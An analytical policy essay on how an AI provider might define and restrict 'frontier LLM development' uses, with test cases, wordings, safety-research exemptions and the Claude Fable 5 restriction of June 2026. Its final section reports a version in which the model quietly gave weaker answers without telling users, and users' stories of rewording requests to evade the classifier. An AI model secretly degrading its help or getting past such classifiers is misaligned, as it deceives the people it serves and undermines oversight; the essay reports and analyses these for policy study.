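- Serving kernel: an engineer at a small cloud company that sells access to open models writes a faster kernel, a low-level program for a graphics processor (GPU), so that the models answer customers sooner.
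- Student model: a student pretrains a language model with 100 million parameters on one GPU. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.
- Hospital model: a hospital fine-tunes an open model, which means training the finished model a little further, to summarise patients' notes.
- Web dataset: a nonprofit removes duplicates and spam from a huge collection of web pages and publishes the result.
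- Phone chip: a phone maker designs a processor that can run small AI models on the phone.
- Agent environments: a contractor builds simulated offices in which AI agents practise tasks and receive scores, and sells them to a frontier lab that competes with the provider.
- Payroll: an accountant at a frontier lab corrects its payroll software.

If the purpose of the category is safety, the agent environments are the best candidate for restriction. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* attributes recent gains in frontier models to further training on specific tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The bottleneck has moved from selecting data to designing rewards, so the contractor who sells these environments is supplying what the lab most needs.

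The student, hospital, phone and payroll cases should stay unrestricted, since none brings a dangerous model noticeably closer. The other three are less clear. A clean dataset or a repaired library helps everyone who trains models, including a reckless developer. A faster serving kernel can also speed up reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts during training.

### Six wordings and their results

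Four of the wordings below adapt phrases from the draft treaty. The purpose test comes from the clause on competitors in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The actor test follows the sample legislation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper.

| Test | Restricted activity |
|---|---|
| Task | Work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training or the design of AI chips |
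| Subject matter | Research and development in machine learning or any other approach to AI |
| Scale | Work on a training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations |
| Purpose | Using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
| Expected effect | Research that would materially advance the general capabilities of AI models |
| Actor | Any use by a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development |

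The next table applies each wording to each case. The last column gives the judgements above. Readers may dispute these, but the other columns do not depend on them.

| Case | Task | Subject | Scale | Purpose | Effect | Actor | Worth restricting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library bug | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Serving kernel | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Doubtful |
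| Student model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hospital model | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Web dataset | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Doubtful |
| Phone chip | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Agent environments | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Payroll | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The task list restricts the student case but not the agent environments case, and the payroll case is the only one that the actor test definitely restricts. The scale, purpose and expected effect tests match the last column most closely. But these eight cases can't show how common each mistake would be, and they happen not to include the kind of work that the scale test handles worst.

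### Task and subject matter

Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing needed
- methods for spreading training over many sites, so that it could escape monitoring, or for evading the treaty's limits on computing
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
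- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A customer can compare a project with such a list quite easily, as a laboratory manager could with the fifteen agents in biology. But a provider that copied this list would include some items that are there for reasons that don't apply to it. The treaty restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence and research that would "undermine verification". Distributed training is on the list mainly because it would let a developer avoid the monitored data centres, and more efficient chips are there partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. No inspection system like the treaty's exists today, so a provider would have to justify these items by their effect on capabilities alone.

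A task list covers too much because beginners and experts do many of the same tasks. For example, a student has to build a small pretraining pipeline to learn how a large one works. Whether a phone chip counts depends on the definition of "AI chip", which Scher and colleagues leave to an unwritten annex.

The list also goes out of date quickly. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the standard view is that pretraining used about 99 percent of a model's training compute in 2023, so someone drafting the list that year would probably have concentrated on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning, and other developers soon followed. The 2023 list would have missed this work. The provider can now add training environments to the list, but many people build them for harmless reasons, such as teaching a program to play chess.

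Scher and colleagues expect the list to need revision, so they would give an international body the power to change it. The body would also answer researchers' questions about the list's limits and sort restricted research into a controlled class, which governments monitor, and a prohibited class. The proposal bases this body on the US agency that makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information is secret. The treaty also forbids governments from assisting prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing. A provider must likewise decide which activities to restrict. A rule against "work on distributed training" leaves unclear whether a model may explain to a student how distributed training works.

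Defining the category by subject matter avoids missing new tasks. The treaty's outer boundary covers machine learning and other approaches to AI, and the notes mention brain-inspired methods and older rule-based AI in case either catches up with machine learning. Used alone, though, a subject-matter definition covers six of the eight cases, including the hospital. It also becomes broader every year without amendment, as more engineers, doctors and scientists use machine learning.

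The treaty exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, so the hospital would not be restricted. However, the exemption holds only if the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels", so a hospital team that discovered a better general training method would lose it, perhaps without realising. "Scientific discovery" is also an awkward example, because AI research is a science, and a system that could make discoveries in any field would be about as general as an AI system can be.

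The transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows how an exemption for applications can fail. Scher and colleagues cite it as an innovation that led to rapid advances, but its inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better method for machine translation. Because translation looks like a specific application, a reviewer at the time could reasonably have exempted the work.

### Scale

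The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The student's model falls far below either limit. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If the student uses 2 billion tokens:

6 × 100 million parameters × 2 billion tokens = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations

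This is about a millionth of the level at which the ban begins. No other test clears a harmless case so decisively.

The choice of number is much less well justified. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The 2023 US executive order on AI set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶, a hundred times the treaty's limit (*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low figure out of caution. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models whose weights anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ calculations. A provider that used the treaty's figure would therefore restrict work on models no more capable than some that are already publicly available.

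Counting the calculations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a failed training run that engineers have to repeat. They also describe a large model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a small model below the threshold. Someone has to decide whether to treat the small model like the large one. The hospital case raises a simpler version of this question, since the open model the hospital fine-tunes may have exceeded the threshold during its original training. The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, handled fine-tuning sensibly by covering a fine-tuned version of a large model only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million.

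The scale test's worst fault is that it misses small experiments with large consequences. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or about 10²¹ calculations in total, a thousandth of the treaty's upper limit. None of the eight test cases is an experiment like this, so they make the scale test look better than it is.

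An argument for this rule is that developers eventually have to test their ideas in large runs, where it would apply. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important methods depends on scale. But by then the provider's model may already have helped with the difficult thinking. Scher and colleagues address this by restricting research separately from training. They would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

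Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, which the drafters of SB 1047 foresaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small version of o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047. A threshold in dollars has similar problems, although inflation and budgets usually change more slowly than algorithms.

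### Purpose and the non-compete clauses

Providers already use the purpose test in their contracts. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collects clauses against competitors from several companies. The table combines some of these with clauses from Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* and the *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

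| Company | What customers may not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Use the service to build a competing product or service, or train competing models |
| OpenAI (2025) | Use output to develop competing models, with a "Permitted Exception" |
| Google, for Gemini (2025) | Use the service to develop competing models |
| Microsoft, for Copilot (2024) | Use the service or its data to create, train or improve any other AI service |
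| Meta, for Llama 2 (2023) | Use the model or its output to improve any other large language model |
| Cognition | Build competing products or train any AI model, unless Cognition approves in writing |

These clauses differ considerably in scope. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers use its output to train models that classify or organise data, as long as they kept the models to themselves. A firm could therefore have trained its own spam filter on ChatGPT's answers, but it would need written permission from Cognition to do the same with Cognition's output. If the hospital trained its model on the provider's answers, Anthropic's clause would probably allow it, because the hospital is not a competitor, but Microsoft's could rule it out if the model counted as an "AI service". Meta dropped its restriction in Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead asked developers to put "Llama"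 in their models' names.

A non-compete clause protects commercial interests, so it doesn't reliably identify dangerous uses. Anthropic's clause covers the serving kernel because the cloud company sells a competing service. It would also cover a rival's office software, but not the government laboratory that never sells its model.

The clause doesn't depend on any training method, so new techniques won't make it obsolete, but its scope changes with the provider's own business. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) mentions that Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. A company already building AI software for hospitals may have become a competitor that month, even if its own work hadn't changed.

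Customers also have trouble finding out what they have agreed to. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of five leading providers in November 2025 and found them vague enough in places that researchers have to guess whether their work is allowed. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. Anthropic's commercial terms are slightly better for customers because most changes take effect only after 30 days.

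Courts may well not enforce the clauses. US courts generally treat online terms as contracts, as Newman and Sawicki note, but a court can still refuse to enforce a clause in a valid contract. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its output. If so, federal copyright law may override a contract that creates much the same protection, and they expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses. When they wrote, no provider had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms, although some had suspended accounts. Researchers were openly training models, including Stanford's Alpaca and GPT4All, on ChatGPT's answers.

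This legal weakness matters less for controlling access than for punishing a breach afterwards, because a provider doesn't need a court to refuse a request. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the restriction. But if the customer already has the answers it wanted, closing the account achieves little, and a lawsuit might fail.

### Expected effect

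The expected-effect test comes closest to describing the harm itself. It has no list to maintain, and it clears the student, the hospital and the phone maker for the right reason: their work won't make the best models better.

Article VIII is hard to apply because it relies on "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" without giving a number for any of them. The biology policies similarly left "reasonably anticipated" open to interpretation for years. A provider could set a number, for example by restricting methods that reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by more than a fifth. But researchers often can't predict how large an improvement will be before they test it.

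A number would also miss progress that comes in small steps. Suppose that twenty teams each make training 5 percent more efficient:

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7

None of the twenty improvements is material by itself, but together they let a developer do 2.7 times as much with the same computers. The library bug and the agent environments are contributions of this kind, so the table has "Probably" rather than "Yes" for the environments.

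A drafter could solve this by restricting anything that contributes to an advance, but such wording has no natural limit. It could even cover payroll, since researchers would presumably stop working if they weren't paid. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar problem with HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill to regulate AI use in important decisions such as hiring. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

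A definition based on the word "advance" would miss a developer who builds a second dangerous model by copying known methods. The draft treaty would stop this with its limits on training runs, but a provider that adopted only the treaty's words about advancing capabilities would not. If the aim is safety, it would be better to restrict work that would materially help someone build a model at or near the frontier. That wording covers copying as well as invention, and it doesn't need yearly revision because its meaning moves with the frontier. The people who apply it would still need up-to-date knowledge of what the best models can do.

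### Actor

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop frontier models instead of the models or their uses. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so US law regulates many financial institutions as institutions. The law mostly regulates drugs one at a time, because drugs change slowly and what a manufacturer does after shipping a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. They consider frontier AI more like finance, and some of its risks, such as the theft of a secret training method, don't belong to any particular model.

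Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Small companies would know at once that the law didn't apply to them, and regulators could track a few large firms more easily than many new models.

Defining the actor this way still requires a definition of frontier research, because the sample law has to specify which research counts towards the $1 billion. It counts the development of models trained on broad data "with the express or foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing typical human thinking across many tasks. But a company would have to apply this definition only once a year, to its accounts. The accounts could be contentious for companies near the threshold, but for most companies, whether they exceed it would be obvious.

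The proposal was designed for a law requiring companies to keep their secrets safe, and it suits that purpose better than access control. Such a law should apply to the whole company, but an access rule that did so would block unrelated uses, such as payroll, as well as research. The rule would also have little effect on the research, because a company that spends over $1 billion a year on frontier models can usually use its own. The developers who would gain most from a better model are somewhat behind, and many of them spend less than $1 billion, so the rule wouldn't cover them.

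A provider could restrict individuals instead, such as the research staff of frontier labs. Scher's estimates of the size of this group range from thousands, if it includes only the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes all software engineers and the employees of AI chip companies. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. A contractor who builds agent environments could be included or excluded, depending on the definition.

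The $1 billion figure should need fewer updates than a threshold based on the number of calculations, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, because the leading companies change less often than their models. It will still become outdated, because a company could reach the frontier for much less if costs fall far enough.

### Combining the tests

A rule that requires a project to meet both the task and scale tests would exclude the student and large projects of other kinds, but it covers none of the eight cases. The library bug, the student model and the web dataset fail the scale test, and the agent environments are not on the task list. If the provider adds environments to the list, the rule covers only them, which is close to ideal. A combined rule therefore depends heavily on keeping every part current.

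An invented example gives a rough idea of the cost in missed cases. Suppose that customers send 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. The task list covers 80 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The scale test covers 50 percent and 1 percent. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful requests covered | Harmless requests covered | Harmful share of everything covered |
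|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 800 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Scale | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Task and scale | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Task or scale | 900 | 5,950 | 13% |

Blocking only the requests flagged by both tests spares nearly all the harmless ones, but it lets through 600 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Blocking any request flagged by either test stops most of the harmful ones, but it also blocks almost 6,000 harmless ones.

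This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Harmless work on a very large training run is likely to involve pretraining or distributed training, so it may meet both tests. If all 1,000 harmless requests in the scale test are also on the task list, the joint rule covers 400 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, a harmful share of 29 percent. That is worse than using scale alone, because the task list removes 100 harmful requests and no harmless ones. A provider should therefore combine tests that fail for different reasons, but each added test requires it to find out one more fact.

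Combining the subject and actor tests gives a narrower rule, because the subject test alone covers too many people and the actor test alone covers too many activities. For example, a provider could restrict "machine learning work by or for a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI". This rule would cover contractors working for such a developer, but not the developer's payroll work or machine learning work by students and hospitals. It also wouldn't cover people outside frontier labs who fix a library bug, write a serving kernel or build a web dataset. However, it would miss a smaller developer that is catching up, which may be the most worrying customer of all. Replacing the spending test with "a developer training a model at or near the frontier" would cover that developer, but the provider would then have to judge how good an unfinished model will be.

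A threshold can also set a starting presumption that evidence can overturn. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, since its threshold creates a presumption and the European Commission can also designate models below it. A provider could presume that work on very large training runs is frontier research unless the customer shows otherwise, and that work on small runs is not unless the provider has specific grounds for concern. Someone would still have to review the doubtful cases, because the threshold alone would not decide them.

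The 2023 executive order combined a broad description of dangerous models with a number that officials could replace. A provider could similarly publish a fixed one-sentence definition of work that helps build a frontier model, along with a list of current examples that it revises every few months. The definition would cover methods not yet listed, and most customers could use the list to check whether their work falls in the category. Any of these combinations would still include a frontier lab's safety researchers, because they also train and test the most capable models.

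## Whether safety research can be exempted

Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, so a restriction that covers them can block work that serves its own goal. The obvious remedy is to exempt safety research, and the argument for doing so rests on three claims:

- Safety research reduces the risk from advanced AI.
- A provider can tell it apart from research that makes models more capable.
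- People doing capability research would not use the exemption as cover.

If all three are true, an exemption costs the provider almost nothing in protection.

### Whether safety research reduces the risk

Some safety research clearly addresses the dangers behind the restriction, and strong models can help with it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten alignment failures, or ways a model departs from what its developers intended. The comparison group was 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. The study covered only failures that public benchmarks (standard tests) or automated audits can measure, and it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. A safety group without access to the strongest models probably loses useful help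 on well-defined problems like these, but it is less clear how much it loses on open-ended research.

Other safety research reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Much of the field evaluates risks, for example by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that such tests are much less useful when competitive pressure keeps developers from holding back a model that does badly. It also argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. This supports the restriction as well as the exemption, since slowing other developers might give safety researchers more time.

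Successful safety research can also speed up capability research. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), alignment problems may hold back progress because companies can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. Suppose a company has engineers check everything its AI agents write because the agents sometimes cheat. A technique that stops the cheating makes the agents safer, but it also frees the engineers to work on the next model. Which effect matters more probably varies by technique, so much safety research reduces risk, but not every project does.

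### Five kinds of work that serve both ends

Training from human feedback is the most familiar overlap between safety and capabilities research. Rewarding a model for the answers people prefer can teach it to decline requests for help making a weapon. The same training teaches it to write better code and clearer summaries, because people prefer competent answers.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to explain its behaviour. They might find a pattern that appears when a model is deceiving a user, and use it to detect deception. The same methods can show why a model keeps failing at arithmetic, which helps engineers fix the problem. Studying a large model also requires software that runs it on many processors and records its internal calculations. Requests for help with that software may look like requests about training infrastructure.

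Safety-focused pretraining is even harder to separate from ordinary pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to the text a model learns from, to make the model more likely to behave well even before later safety training. The method needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper recommends building safety methods into existing training pipelines, because developers are more likely to adopt a method with a low "safety tax", meaning little extra work and little loss of capability. But following this advice makes safety research look more like ordinary pretraining, because the pipeline code is the same whether the added documents describe well-behaved AI systems or solved mathematics problems.

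Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including whether an agent could do AI research alone. A good evaluation has realistic tasks and an automatic score, and a developer needs both for reinforcement learning too. One customer could use the contractor's simulated offices from the earlier test cases as a safety test, while another could use them to train a model.

Research on overseeing AI agents can similarly help make them more capable. A second model might monitor an agent's actions and flag the bad ones. If it can reliably recognise poor work, a developer can also use it to grade the agent during training. A monitor that only detects stolen passwords would do little to improve a model's general abilities.

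Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that capability and safety research are still distinct because they need different evidence. Capability researchers show what a system can do and try to raise its average performance, while safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even under attack, and limit the worst outcomes. If a model passes 99.9 percent of its tests, safety researchers care most about the other 0.1 percent. A provider could apply this distinction by asking whether a project looks for failures or for gains. However, only four of the ten alignment papers Navaie examined in a pilot reported worst-case or adversarial results. The distinction might well exclude much of what researchers call alignment, although one person coded this small sample and the true share of papers reporting such results could plausibly be anywhere from 17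 to 69 percent.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurements in *Safetywashing*, a paper named after their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models.

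They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark. Without ties, the rank correlation for n models is:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8, or 80 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. The table gives some of their results, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

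| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight experiments | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% |
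| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. On those with negative correlations, more capable models did worse, in that they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Arguments about a topic poorly predicted its result. One common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. An exemption for "calibration research" would therefore cover both work that is closely tied to capability and work that is not.

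The study compared finished models, so anyone drafting an exemption can't use it to determine whether a particular research project would make a model more capable. For example, a method that improved only a model's truthfulness would still be evaluated on a benchmark that tracks capability. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Later work has mostly confirmed the entanglement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. For example, rankings on BBQ accuracy, a widely reported bias test, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. The general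 findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

Benchmarks that check whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception. They measured something distinct, and models that did well on them tended to refuse too many harmless requests. Desai and colleagues also found that tests graded by a language model resembled each other more than tests on the same subject did, so part of any measured overlap may come from how researchers score the tests.

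Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar dependence in R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision and recall, and had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also easy to game. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

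F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beat five of the 21 real models. The correlations were also unstable. The 0.16 correlation came from twenty models, and it had been 0.85 across the first nine. Ren and colleagues used only slightly more models, so their individual percentages deserve some caution.

Researchers can use a benchmark for something other than its original purpose. GPQA's creators hoped that it would support experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but Wang and colleagues used it, together with MMLU, to measure what a model knows. A provider therefore can't rely on the word "safety" to identify work that is separate from capability research, though none of this means that safety research usually advances capability.

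### What safety researchers reported in June 2026

When Anthropic introduced its restriction in June 2026, researchers had trouble applying the distinction to their own projects. The text, as revised that month, lists pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and machine-learning chip design as examples of restricted work. Anthropic added that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". The passage does not exempt safety research.

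One safety researcher talked to many friends in the field the day after the release and reported that almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits. The researcher named safety-focused pretraining, later safety training and interpretability as close to the boundary. They were very reluctant to use the model, which at that point gave no notice when it limited its help.

This testimony comes from one circle of acquaintances and was collected within a day, before Anthropic made the limits visible. It is good evidence that the wording left specialists unsure, but it doesn't show how many safety projects the classifier flagged, which the researchers had no way to count. After the change, another user gave a more concrete report, though it concerns a single request. The user said they were moved to the older model while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning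 paper, and that the quality of the work was still high.

### Whether people would abuse an exemption

Capability researchers already have reasons to call their work safety research. Ren and colleagues describe how work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers often gets the label by default, how companies report flattering safety scores for publicity, and how applicants adjust their proposals to appeal to funders. Access to the strongest model would be another reason. Few applicants for access would have to lie, because much capability research has some safety benefit they could honestly describe.

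This problem is worse if safety researchers are a small minority. Suppose that 1,000 requests fall in the restricted category, 100 of them from safety researchers, who all claim the exemption. If 5 percent of the other 900 requests also claim it, the provider exempts 145 requests, and 45 of them, or 31 percent, are not safety research. If 30 percent claim it, the provider exempts 370 requests, and 73 percent of them are not safety research. These figures are invented, but they show that most exemptions can go to people who aren't doing safety research, even when most people are honest.

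Exempting honest safety researchers can still help reckless developers. A safety researcher who finds a better way to train agents will usually want to publish it, and a reckless developer can then read it without ever sending the provider a request.

### Exempting a topic, a purpose or an institution

A provider could exempt a list of topics. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates "forward alignment", meaning efforts to make models safe through training and design, from "backward alignment", which limits the harm from imperfect models through monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. Exempting only monitoring and testing would be fairly safe, since most of this work leaves the model unchanged. But the exemption would leave out safety-focused pretraining and training from human feedback, and a developer could still turn an exempted test into training material.

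An exemption by stated purpose would cover anyone who says their work is meant to make AI safer. The 2017 exclusions for security research also depend on purpose, but they specify a recipient, such as the company that has to fix a flaw. Safety researchers mostly publish their work for anyone to read, so the provider has no comparable recipient to check.

Exempting approved institutions would be a form of verified access, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already allows in some other fields. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and mentioned none for AI research. The less restricted model was initially available only to a set of US organisations. Members of the life sciences programme are still subject to the safeguards on other kinds of work.

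| Exemption | What the provider checks | Who may benefit wrongly | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject of a request | Developers who train models on exempted tests | Researchers working on safer training |
| Stated purpose | The researcher's own account | Anyone willing to call the work safety research | Researchers who don't think to explain their aims |
| Approved institution | The organisation, with occasional reviews | Capability teams at approved organisations | Students and independent researchers |

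Institutional approval works least well at a frontier lab, where the safety and capability teams may share code and colleagues. A provider could reduce this problem by approving projects instead of whole organisations, as the biology committees do. An applicant would describe the experiment, who will hold the resulting weights and what the team plans to publish. Approval would take weeks, which is acceptable for a large training project but too long for a student with a question.

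### The objection that exemptions favour insiders

Critics of the June restriction objected that Anthropic had in effect exempted itself, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their reactions. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the leading lab could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would keep growing. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, expected such concentration of power to slow science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

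Some of these critics did not oppose restrictions in general. In Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent, and mainly criticized the limits on AI development. An exemption for approved institutions would address part of the complaint, but the provider would then choose who may use its best model to study AI, including the people who check the provider's own safety claims.

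In Navaie's pilot, none of the ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent, but they are unlikely to be common. A doctoral student who repeats a frontier lab's experiment and gets a different answer may therefore contribute more than an additional researcher inside the lab would. But that student is also less likely than a large institute to pass an institutional check for access.

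The reply is that insiders have advantages of their own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that researchers at frontier labs may have more resources and time to develop strong ideas than the people in its comparison group. Outsiders also lose less than the critics implied if flagged requests still go to a fairly capable older model. The conflict of interest remains, but a provider could reduce it by letting an outside panel decide on applications and by accepting individuals as well as institutions.

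Such a panel's workload would depend on how the category is defined. If the provider restricts only work that would materially help someone build a model at or near the frontier, most monitoring, interpretability and replication work on existing models needs no exemption. The panel would mainly review proposals for new training methods, where safety and capability are hardest to separate. Few outside groups have the computing power to try these methods at scale, so there would probably be few enough proposals for the panel to examine each one.

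## The restriction on frontier model development in Claude Fable 5

Since June 2026, Anthropic has restricted what it calls "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model, such as Claude), with no stated exemption for safety research and no outside panel. It has since changed how the restriction works, which examples it gives and which models are covered. Its only published estimate of the restriction's reach is for a version it withdrew within two days.

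### The hidden limits of June 9

The restriction first appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card for Fable 5. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier LLM development, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the customer. Requests about cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, visibly fell back to an older model.

The passage Willison copied listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it. Steering vectors are numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a provider could switch on only for flagged requests. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It did not say how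 much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic explained the secrecy the next day in a statement reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Mowshowitz. If customers see a notice whenever a classifier flags them, they can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. A visible classifier therefore has to recognise many disguised versions of a request, so it also catches more harmless work. A hidden classifier gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly and release the model sooner.

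Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning and repeated some users' stories that illustrate it. One claimed that Fable 5 would help with interpretability research if the user wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". Another said they had removed every mention of adversaries and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Mowshowitz presumed they were mostly joking, but pointed out that people with bad intentions could do the same.

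Secrecy created a problem even for people the classifier might never flag. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) described it from the position of someone who runs a small travel app and trains some of its models. If Claude gives bad advice about a training pipeline, the model may have made a mistake, the developer may have left out important information, or a hidden policy may have weakened the answer. The developer can't tell which, and so has to doubt every poor answer about machine learning.

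### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. By the evening of June 10, Anthropic had told *WIRED* and *Fortune* that it would make the limits visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on June 11. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

According to the revised card (Anthropic, 2026), a flagged request in Claude's own apps now goes automatically to an Opus model, and a notice tells the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Users who think a flag is wrong can report it in the app or submit an appeal form.

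Anthropic warned that this would increase false positives. In the revised card, Anthropic acknowledges that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. That statement covers all of Fable 5's classifiers, so it doesn't show how imprecise this one was.

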